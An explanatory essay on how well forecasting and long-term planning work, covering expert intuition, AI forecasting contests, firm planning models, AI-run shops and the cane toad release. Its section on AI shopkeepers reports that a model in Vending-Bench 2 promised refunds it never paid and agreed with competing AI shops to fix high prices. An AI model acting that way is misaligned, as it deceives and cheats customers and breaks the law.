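Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting experts' mistakes and Gary Klein for documenting their good intuitions. In 2009 they published a joint account, summarised by Sotala, of when to trust an expert. The expert's field must have high validity, meaning stable links between observable cues and what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, while long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual shares have almost none.

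Validity doesn't require certainty, so they can class poker and warfare as uncertain fields that still reward skill. Suppose a commander has a 60 per cent chance of winning each of nine independent battles, and whoever wins most of them wins the war. The commander can't predict which battles will go well but has a 73 per cent chance of winning the war.

Kahneman and Klein took the failure of Tetlock's experts as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If each egg had an even chance of being female, there was a seven in eight chance that at least one would be. An analyst in 1870, before any of them was conceived, could not have known that all three would be male.

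That example is convincing for forecasts decades ahead. The experts' failure is weaker evidence, because they also lacked the second condition. Most had never received regular scores for their predictions, so they might have failed even if the subject had been learnable. When the Good Judgment Project supplied precise questions and regular scores, some people became very good at forecasts of up to a year. Sotala adds that validity depends on the tools available. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to identify which cues mattered.

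### Six years in a child's life

Individual lives may be even harder to forecast than countries. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues tested how well life outcomes can be predicted in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents.

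1. Each team received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine.
2. For half the families, the team also received six outcomes from when the child was 15. They included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had suffered an eviction.
3. The team could use any method to predict the same outcomes for other families, which the organisers kept back.
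4. The organisers compared the results with a simple model that used only four facts, such as the mother's education and how the child was doing at nine.

On the organisers' scale, predicting the average for everybody scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11 per cent smaller than guessing the average would have given. The four-fact model did nearly as well. Whichever method they used, the teams tended to make their big mistakes on the same families.

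In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues looked for the reasons, partly by interviewing 40 of the families. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = variation among people with the same recorded facts + (prediction − those people's average)²

The second part is learning error. With 13,000 facts and about 2,100 examples, an algorithm finds many patterns that are only coincidences. More families or a better algorithm would reduce this error. The first part would remain even if the algorithm learned everything it could from the data.

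But some of that remainder is only missing information. Suppose two children have identical records at nine, and then one loses her father at eleven and her grades fall. If he was already ill when she was nine, a medical file could have distinguished the two children, but if he died in a car crash, nothing anyone could have recorded two years earlier would have helped. A superintelligence could reduce learning error and might find ways to collect the missing facts, but it still couldn't predict such a crash two years ahead.

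The challenge doesn't establish how large each part is. The teams' shared mistakes suggest that lack of skill wasn't their main problem, though they all learned from the same small set of examples. The teams also couldn't update their predictions over the six years, a limit few people who help children face. A school that checks a pupil's grades every term can notice the drop soon after the father's death and offer help without having predicted it.

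### AI forecasters in late 2026

Sotala suggested in 2016 that an AI could forecast as Flack did, but investigate all the possibilities at once. Current systems work much like this. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. The system used three smaller agents, drew on 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. This took five minutes and cost eight dollars. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can check them until 2040.

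ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. It generates some questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, had passed them on the market questions, which more often require judgement about unusual events. The superforecasters still had a clear lead on those questions in April.

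Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. AI systems may also be copying the market. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

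Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the decision of September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, and the market-implied probability was a little over 90 per cent. The cut happened, but one correct forecast at 100 per cent is weak evidence of better judgement, since simply rounding up the market's figure would have produced the same forecast.

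Live contests don't rely on an old human baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

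| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result is effectively a draw, because results varied enough from question to question that either side could be ahead by about six points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

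In the open Metaculus Cup, which ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. The Hindustan Times reports that the developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But a cup has only about fifty questions, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament of that size, a forecaster with noisy estimates would beat a perfect one 24 per cent of the time.

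These contests cover at most about four months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but it began in 2024, so the longest ones are still open. Evidence from human forecasters suggests that how far ahead events can be predicted will depend heavily on the subject. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years earlier, specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast about AI published in 2021. The forecast's technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

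### Are the best people near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams with simple software. They argue that much of the error comes from chance, which nobody can remove, and that people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

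Chance could account for most of the error in people's forecasts and still leave room for a much better forecaster. If the best possible Brier score on a set of questions were 0.20 and the best people scored 0.25, four-fifths of their error would be unavoidable, but a better forecaster could still eliminate the rest. So the argument depends on how large the gap is between the best people and the best possible score.

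*AI and Its Consequences* answered Narayanan and Kapoor by giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Contest results leave room for argument over "most trained humans", because the best bots now beat nearly everyone who enters, but AI has only drawn level with a team of professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a draw if people are near the limit of what can be predicted, but there would also be a brief draw if AI were in the process of overtaking people. Alexander thinks that another year or two of results should settle which is happening.

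In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans at about 70 per cent. The best evidence on the other side is a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues try hard to make matches even, and that the market's small gain was still half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a guess of 50 per cent by about three times as much as the markets did on sports.

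His estimates of the ceiling are more speculative. They use a scale on which the average person scores 0, professionals 35 and an all-knowing forecaster 100. He puts the ceiling at 56 if AI improves on people as much as markets improved on simple models, and at 65 if it matches the lead an elite team claims over ordinary superforecasters. Both figures assume that another improvement of a familiar size is possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

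Some of AI's advantage may come from doing more research rather than from better judgement. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He changed his mind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often use judgement as a shortcut when the full analysis would take too long, and an AI needs to do this less often because it works faster.

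### When someone acts on the forecast

To choose between options, a decision-maker has to know what each would lead to, and ordinary tournament questions don't test this. Even a correct answer to a conditional question, such as "Will there be a recession if the opposition wins?", can mislead. The opposition may win because the economy is already failing, in which case a recession is likely after its victory but not because of it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. To study cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that, unlike an election, researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

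The forecast can also change the event, as it did for the nervous bank depositors. Suppose an analyst publishes a probability p that one country will invade another, and the defender sends more troops to the border when p is higher. Let the true chance of invasion be

q = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the defender ignored the analyst, the chance of invasion would be 60 per cent. But publishing a forecast of 60 per cent lowers the chance to 30 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 40 per cent matches the chance it produces. If the analyst instead said that invasion was certain, the chance would drop to 10 per cent. War is therefore four times as likely after the accurate forecast as after the alarmist one, although the defender would presumably stop listening to an analyst who always raised the alarm.

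If a forecaster warns of an invasion and none comes, people can't easily tell whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent it. Forecasters whose advice people follow may therefore lose the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

In markets, acting on a forecast tends to use up its value, because buying an underpriced bet raises its price. One of Preseen's developers turned 35 dollars into nearly two million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, by using an AI to look for mispriced bets. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

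### Small advantages, used often

Despite these limits, a small gain in accuracy can be worth a great deal to someone who acts on many forecasts. Suppose a trader can bet a dollar at even odds on events that have a 52 per cent chance of happening. Each bet gains four cents on average, though at first luck outweighs that gain.

| Independent bets | Average profit | Typical variation from luck | Chance of being ahead |
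|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.04 | $1 | 52% |
| 100 | $4 | $10 | about 65% |
| 2,500 | $100 | $50 | about 98% |

A person might need hours to find and study each bet. An AI that places 300 a week would reach 2,500 in about two months, even if its judgement were no better than the person's.

The calculation fails if the bets all go wrong for the same reason. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months even more than AI experts had. Someone who had used the superforecasters' forecasts to bet on a hundred questions about AI would have made largely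 the same mistake on many of them.

A shipping company that checks every day needs a forecast of war only as far ahead as it takes to reroute its vessels, perhaps a week. A forecast from human superforecasters can take that long and cost more than 10,000 dollars, while a year of daily AI forecasts at eight dollars each would cost about 2,900 dollars. Tetlock and Gardner argue that the consequences of a shock can be much easier to predict than the shock itself, so a forecaster who missed the event may still be useful the next day.

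Frequent updating helps only if the forecaster can tell news from noise. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards an end to American interest rate rises. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the central bank had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI that based its forecasts on market prices would have shifted them in the wrong direction.

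The forecast's value also depends on how its user can act on it. The shipping company can't prevent the war but can avoid the war zone, and a trader who foresees the war can profit from it without influencing either army.

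## Running a company: plans that take years

The shipping company that can reroute its vessels within a week must also decide whether to order new ones, which take years to build and decades to pay for themselves. It can't work out from a daily forecast of war how many tankers the world will need in fifteen years. Companies make many long-term decisions like this.

### Barak and Edelman's two firms

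Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI would have little advantage over people in such decisions. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every job, including chief executive.

1. Engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.
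2. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the less a sophisticated model gains over a simple one, as with the weather. Beyond some point, rules of thumb do equally well.
3. Better information processing therefore helps an engineer a great deal and a chief executive much less.
4. People can use AI for the short-term work. An AI that makes long-term plans has to beat people who have these tools, not people working alone.
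5. The firm run entirely by AI would therefore have only a small advantage, if any.

An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human executive could follow that reasoning and later check whether market share had risen. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive that instead chooses strategies nobody could check this way, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons spread over a vast number of variations. The company would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years before it produced results. Barak and Edelman doubt a board would agree to this, and they think elaborate plans are much less useful in the real world than in chess because so much is unpredictable.

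Two readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that scientists also pursue long programmes whose value is unclear for years. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. The other noted that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that none exist.

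### Swedish test scores

Their main evidence comes from the Swedish army, which for decades tested nearly every man in the country at about age 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the results with the men's later occupations. The cognitive score runs from 1 to 9, and each point is worth half a standard deviation. The middle fifth of men get a 5, and the top 4 per cent get a 9.

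| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Average annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

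Barak and Edelman point out that the people who make long-term decisions score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers, though many of them earn more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

But boards also choose executives for other qualities. The army's psychologists interviewed the men and gave them a second score, for traits such as emotional stability and initiative. Dal Bó and colleagues found that academic economists and political scientists scored among the lowest on this measure, well below executives and politicians. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 26,000 Swedish chief executives and estimated how much each trait raised a man's chance of becoming one. The interview score had a weight of 58 per cent, the cognitive score 31 per cent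 and height 12 per cent. An employer who wants several qualities in one person usually has to accept less of each, so executives would have a lower average cognitive score than doctors even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs.

Among executives, those with higher scores tend to run bigger firms and earn more. Adams and colleagues found that pay rose almost in a straight line with each trait, most steeply with cognitive ability, and they found no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap. If intelligence stopped helping with long-term plans, pay should level off among the highest scorers.

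Other results in the same study support Barak and Edelman. The three traits explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in executives' pay, and almost none of the differences in how they ran their firms. For every head of a large firm, there were also more than 100 men in lower management with better combinations of traits. Barak and Edelman argue that companies paying such high salaries would hire cleverer people if it helped. That may be true, but experience, connections and luck also affect who gets the job, and boards can't easily tell which candidate will make better decisions.

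Even a small improvement in decisions can be valuable at a large firm. A decision that raises the value of a ten-billion-kronor company by 1 per cent adds 100 million kronor, about fifty times what the heads of large firms in the table earn in a year. Intelligence could therefore have diminishing returns in percentage terms and still be worth paying a great deal for.

The biggest weakness of the Swedish evidence is its narrow range. The gap between doctors and the heads of large firms is about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points. All these men read at similar speeds and could attend only one meeting at a time. An AI executive could read every customer complaint and every contract the firm had signed. We can learn almost nothing about the value of that ability by comparing people who differ by five IQ points.

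In his page on chaos for AI Impacts, Heninger accepts part of the argument. He says that unpredictability reduces the marginal benefit of intelligence, which is the improvement that comes from having a little more of it. But he says it does not reduce the skill needed for the best possible performance, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply. He adds that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would be enough to explain the Swedish scores. He also doubts that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. He thinks the argument makes the likely gap smaller but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

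### How far ahead a firm needs to see

Barak and Edelman's AI executive chooses one strategy and sticks to it, which few firms do. An executive sets a budget, then changes it after seeing the quarter's sales. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) modelled how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep making such changes.

In one version of their model, a firm decides how much to produce in each period while the most profitable amount keeps changing. It loses money when its output is wrong, and also whenever it changes its output:

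loss = ½(output − best output)² + ½α(change in output)²

α is the adjustment cost. Because the change is squared, one large change costs twice as much as two changes of half the size. A firm can meet a small rise in demand with overtime, but for a large one it must hire people, buy machines and find new suppliers. This assumption favours long-range forecasts, because an early warning lets the firm spread a large change over several periods.

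Each period the firm receives new forecasts for every future period. Its best policy is to set output at a weighted average of its current output and all the forecasts, with less weight on the more distant ones. Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the firm values each period's money at 95 per cent of the previous period's. Their formula then gives a forecast for ten periods ahead about a four-hundredth of the weight of the forecast for the current period.

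In a 2018 draft, Millner and Heyen ask how the firm would divide a fixed total of forecasting accuracy between near and distant periods. Even with very high adjustment costs, the firm would put most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into any beyond ten, which is two and a half years if new forecasts come every quarter. A firm that gets the distant future wrong today can correct its mistake as that future comes closer and new forecasts arrive. Someone who ignored those later forecasts could reach the opposite conclusion, because the distant future is the most uncertain and so seems to offer the most to learn.

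An example with the same kind of costs shows how much advance warning is worth. A bakery sells 100,000 loaves a quarter, and demand will jump to 140,000 and stay there. Each quarter, a gap of g thousand loaves between output and demand costs the bakery 100g² dollars. Changing output by c thousand loaves costs 100c² dollars if adjustment is cheap and 1,000c² dollars if it is expensive. The table gives the lowest possible total cost of the jump.

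| Warning before demand jumps | Total cost, cheap adjustment | Total cost, expensive adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $99,000 | $432,000 |
| One quarter | $76,000 | $347,000 |
| Two quarters | $72,000 | $302,000 |
| One year | $72,000 | $265,000 |
| Two years | $72,000 | $251,000 |
| Unlimited | $72,000 | $250,000 |

If adjustment is cheap, a quarter's warning gives the bakery 85 per cent of the saving it would get from perfect foresight. If adjustment is expensive, a quarter's warning gives it 47 per cent, and it needs a year's warning to get 92 per cent. It isn't worth paying much to see beyond two years in either case.

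Some decisions don't fit the model. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who can't change crops mid-season. Likewise, a manufacturer whose new plant takes five years to build needs some idea of demand five years ahead. The model also leaves out bankruptcy and irreversible choices. It assumes that the firm can't influence its surroundings, which is reasonable for a bakery but not for a company that dominates its market.

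Where the model does apply, short-range forecasts are most of what a long-lived firm needs. Barak and Edelman grant that AI will be much better than people at short-range work, so this undermines their third step. They could reply that the human executive gets the same forecasts from AI advisers. The two firms would then differ only in how well each uses the forecasts and how much delay a human decision adds. A day's delay hardly matters when building a factory takes years, but it matters much more in setting prices if a competitor changes its prices every hour.

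### Learning from results that arrive years later

An executive also has to learn which decisions work. Barak and Edelman argue that this will be hard for AI because of how reinforcement learning works. A system tries actions, and training makes the ones rewarded for good results more likely. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a task, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The system finishes a 100-step task in about 13 per cent of attempts, but a 500-step task in only about one attempt in 24,000. The signal it learns from shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

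Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found a much gentler relationship. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct answer. A network could have learned from each reward immediately, but the researchers made the training method spread the credit for it over many earlier answers as well. They varied this horizon h from 1 to 256 answers and counted how many attempts the networks needed to get 99 per cent right. The results were close to a straight line:

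attempts needed ≈ A + Bh

A is a fixed amount of training that depends on the difficulty of the task, and B is the extra training needed for each step of horizon. Longer horizons need more training because rewards for unrelated answers act as noise. The noise grows in proportion to the horizon, so averaging it out takes proportionally more examples. The line fitted less well at short horizons and for the larger networks.

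The two results are compatible because they concern different problems, and a company faces both. Hilton and colleagues measured how hard it is to work out which action deserves the credit, while Barak and Edelman are worried about never reaching a reward at all. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the digit task doesn't involve this second problem, because each image is independent of what the network did before, so there are no dead ends and the network never has to search for a rewarding path.

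Intermediate results make a long task much easier to learn. If the system in the 500-step example gets a useful signal every ten steps, it reaches the next signal 82 per cent of the time and can learn one stage at a time. Companies have many signals of this kind, including monthly sales and the number of customers who come back. These signals can also mislead, since a firm can raise this year's profit by cancelling the research it will need in five years. Another approach is to lengthen the task gradually. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites the result of Hilton and colleagues to support matching the number of steps to the agent's competence.

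Learning from whole examples takes too long if each one lasts years, even if the experience needed grows only in proportion to the planning horizon. A thousand attempts at a five-year strategy, one after another, would take 5,000 years. Human executives don't learn that way either, as few see more than half a dozen such strategies through in a career. They rely on experience with shorter tasks and on what they know of other companies, and an AI can learn from both.

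### AI shopkeepers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the testing company Andon Labs, let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, and refused to sell illegal goods, but it lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, it turned down $100 for a product worth $15. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling them tungsten cubes for far less than it had paid.

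A second phase used newer models, better software and more machines, including ones in New York and London. Anthropic reports that the shop became much better at setting profitable prices, and that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to keep Claudius to its targets, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Because it shared Claudius's weakness, it couldn't do much to correct it.

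Staff could still exploit the shop's tendency to please people, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems remained. Claudius was once ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids.

Simulated shops allow more trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI models 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of two dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with 2,218 dollars on average, compared with 844 for a person who tried the task once, but its worst run ended with 476, less than it started with. Every model had some runs that failed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one, Claude believed a delivery hadn't arrived and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report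 the charge to the FBI as a crime.

These collapses weren't clearly related to when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. The models seldom recovered once they had gone wrong. They received new information every simulated day but interpreted it in light of the original mistake.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model made some of its money by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. In a related contest between several AI shops, it agreed with its competitors to keep prices high. A simulation that ends after a year rewards this behaviour, but a real company might lose its customers or end up in court.

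### Bad luck or bad judgement

Hardly any of these failures came from unpredictability. Claudius didn't need a forecast to know that 100 dollars is more than 15, or that selling below cost loses money, and it could have looked up the law on onions. A shop can't predict which snacks people will want next month, but it can cope by ordering a few of each and reordering whatever sells.

More recent models still have weaknesses of judgement that matter for long projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 17 November 2026, reports how six of them did on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. By Epoch's grading, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch found that in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts,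 reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. It also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

An agent that sticks with its first attempt gives up the main advantage of feedback. If it also overrates its own work, it won't detect its mistakes, much as the Go program KataGo didn't detect that its stones were doomed. Sotala's reply to the limits of prediction assumes that the agent recognises its mistakes, but Epoch's results suggest that these models often don't in open-ended research.

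Better models and procedures can reduce errors of judgement, as the shop's move from losses to profits suggests. They would help much less with predicting the demand for tankers in fifteen years. But running a vending machine hardly tests Barak and Edelman's claim about long-term strategy, because a bad order costs a few dollars and the shopkeeper finds out within days. A fair test would compare human and AI executives using the same AI tools at firms that make large, slow investments, and it would take years to produce a result.

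## Releasing the cane toad: acts that cannot be undone

An AI shopkeeper that buys too many snacks can buy fewer next week, but some mistakes are harder to correct. In 1935, government scientists in Queensland, Australia, released cane toads, large poisonous toads from the Americas, to eat the beetles that were damaging the sugar crop. The toads had little effect on the beetles and spread across the north of the continent, and nobody has managed to correct the mistake since.

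### From Honolulu to Gordonvale

Beetle larvae had been eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane since at least the 1880s. The state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had spent about 25 years testing insecticides, fungi and other remedies, but those that worked cost too much. At a conference in 1932, the scientist Raquel Dexter reported that cane toads in Puerto Rico ate large numbers of beetles. Sugar growers took 150 toads from there to Hawaii, and the Bureau decided to try them too.

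According to the Queensland Historical Atlas's *Introducing the cane toad*, Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the Bureau, and two colleagues collected 102 toads from lawns in Honolulu on 1 June 1935. All but one reached Gordonvale, in northern Queensland, on 22 June. They laid eggs on 1 July, and on 19 August, 58 days after the first toads arrived, the Bureau released 2,400 toads around the town.

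Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases in December 1935. The Bureau and the growers then lobbied the Queensland government, which lobbied the prime minister, who lifted the ban in September 1936 (PestSmart, *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*). According to Downie (2023), 62,000 young toads bred from the Hawaiian ones were released.

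The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* reports that the toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles and are moving west by 40 to 60 km a year. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that they occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United Kingdom. They do most harm by poisoning the predators that eat them. Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, fell by more than 90 per cent. The related lace monitor declines when toads first arrive but is still common in many places they colonised long ago.

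### What people could have found out in 1935

Historians have found no evidence that the Bureau checked whether the toads would eat Queensland's beetles, which were different species from those in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. The adult beetles fly, and toads hunt on the ground. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* says that Queensland's scientists had made observations that should have raised doubts, but that the people in charge ignored them.

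The toads' success in Puerto Rico was also uncertain. *Of Toads and May beetles* cites a 1984 argument that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936, not the toads, had reduced the beetles there. Comparing similar fields with and without toads would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The Bureau could easily have run a trial, since it had already built a wire-mesh pen to keep the toads from escaping. It could have enclosed plots of growing cane in the same way, let beetles fly inside, put toads in half the enclosures and counted the grubs at the end of the season. A careless test could have made the toads look useful, though, because a hungry toad in a bare pen would probably eat any beetle within reach.

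A second trial could have offered toads to a few captive lizards and snakes. The men in Honolulu evidently knew about the poison, since they took care to avoid the glands on the toads' backs. But according to The Conversation, nobody understood what the poison would do to native animals that tried to eat the toads.

Neither trial could have shown how far the toads would spread or which species would recover. But if the first trial had shown that the toads didn't protect the cane, the Bureau would have had no reason to release them.

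Froggatt didn't need a detailed forecast either. He pointed out that the toad had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year. But one correct warning is weak evidence for heeding every such warning. In 1926 Australia introduced an Argentinian moth that brought the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, under control, and a rule against releasing foreign species would have prevented that success. People remember the failure better. *The Importance of Long-Term Social Research in Enabling Participation* describes a 2009 telephone survey, part of a dengue control project, that asked for examples of biological pest control, and 62 per cent of respondents named the cane toad.

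### Why later reactions failed

A female cane toad lays up to 40,000 eggs at a time, according to *Mechanisms, costs, and carry‐over effects of cannibal‐induced developmental plasticity*. If someone destroyed 99 per cent of a clutch that size, 400 eggs would remain, and only two would need to survive and breed to replace the parents.

In the first weeks, the toads were still near a few known release sites, and a determined search might have caught them all. Froggatt's ban stopped new releases but did not remove the toads already in the wild. Western Australia declared the toad vermin in 1950. The first survey of the harm to native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release, and federal money for research followed in 1986.

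As with a falling pole, a response that comes too late can't work, however well designed. By 1975 even an agent that noticed the damage instantly would have had no way to reverse it. The Australian government said in 2010 that it would probably never be possible to control the toads nationwide. The toads have also changed. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that those at the western edge of the invasion now spread much faster than others.

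A bakery that expands too much can shrink again if it pays the adjustment costs, but no amount of money spent so far has removed the cane toads.

### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by the economists Arrow and Fisher and another by Claude Henry, explain why an irreversible act needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Suppose a government may build on a stretch of wilderness. If it waits, it can still build after learning that the wilderness has little value, but if it builds first, it cannot restore wilderness that it later learns was precious. Waiting lets the government use what it learns, and economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value. According to a reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, Arrow and Fisher conclude that people should convert such land more slowly when they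 are uncertain what it will be worth.

For example, an act might have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 120. The agent can find out which by waiting, but the delay reduces the payoff by 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 0.6 × 90 | 54 |
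| Act now, and undo a bad result for a total loss of 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 | 56 |

When the agent can undo the act with little loss, acting now is slightly better than waiting, as Sotala's argument for fast correction would suggest. But this assumes that the attempt to undo it works. If it works with probability q, acting now is worth 12 + 44q, which is more than the 54 from waiting only if q is above about 95 per cent. For the cane toads, q was probably close to zero within a few years of their release.

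To be useful, waiting also has to produce information. An agent that waits, learns nothing and acts anyway gets 2 on average instead of 12. The ban on releasing toads lasted nine months, long enough for a first trial, but it ended because of lobbying, not because anyone had tested the toads.

An imperfect trial can still be worth waiting for. If it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, waiting for it is worth about 33. Even waiting for a trial that is right 61 per cent of the time is slightly better than acting at once.

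Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. In the example, acting now becomes better if waiting loses more than 80, as it might if the opportunity is about to disappear. In September 1935, people could have hunted down the released toads and fetched more from Honolulu if they regretted it, but leaving the toads to breed was not easy to reverse. A government that cuts pollution and then finds that the pollution was harmless can allow it again, but it can't restore an ecosystem that pollution has destroyed.

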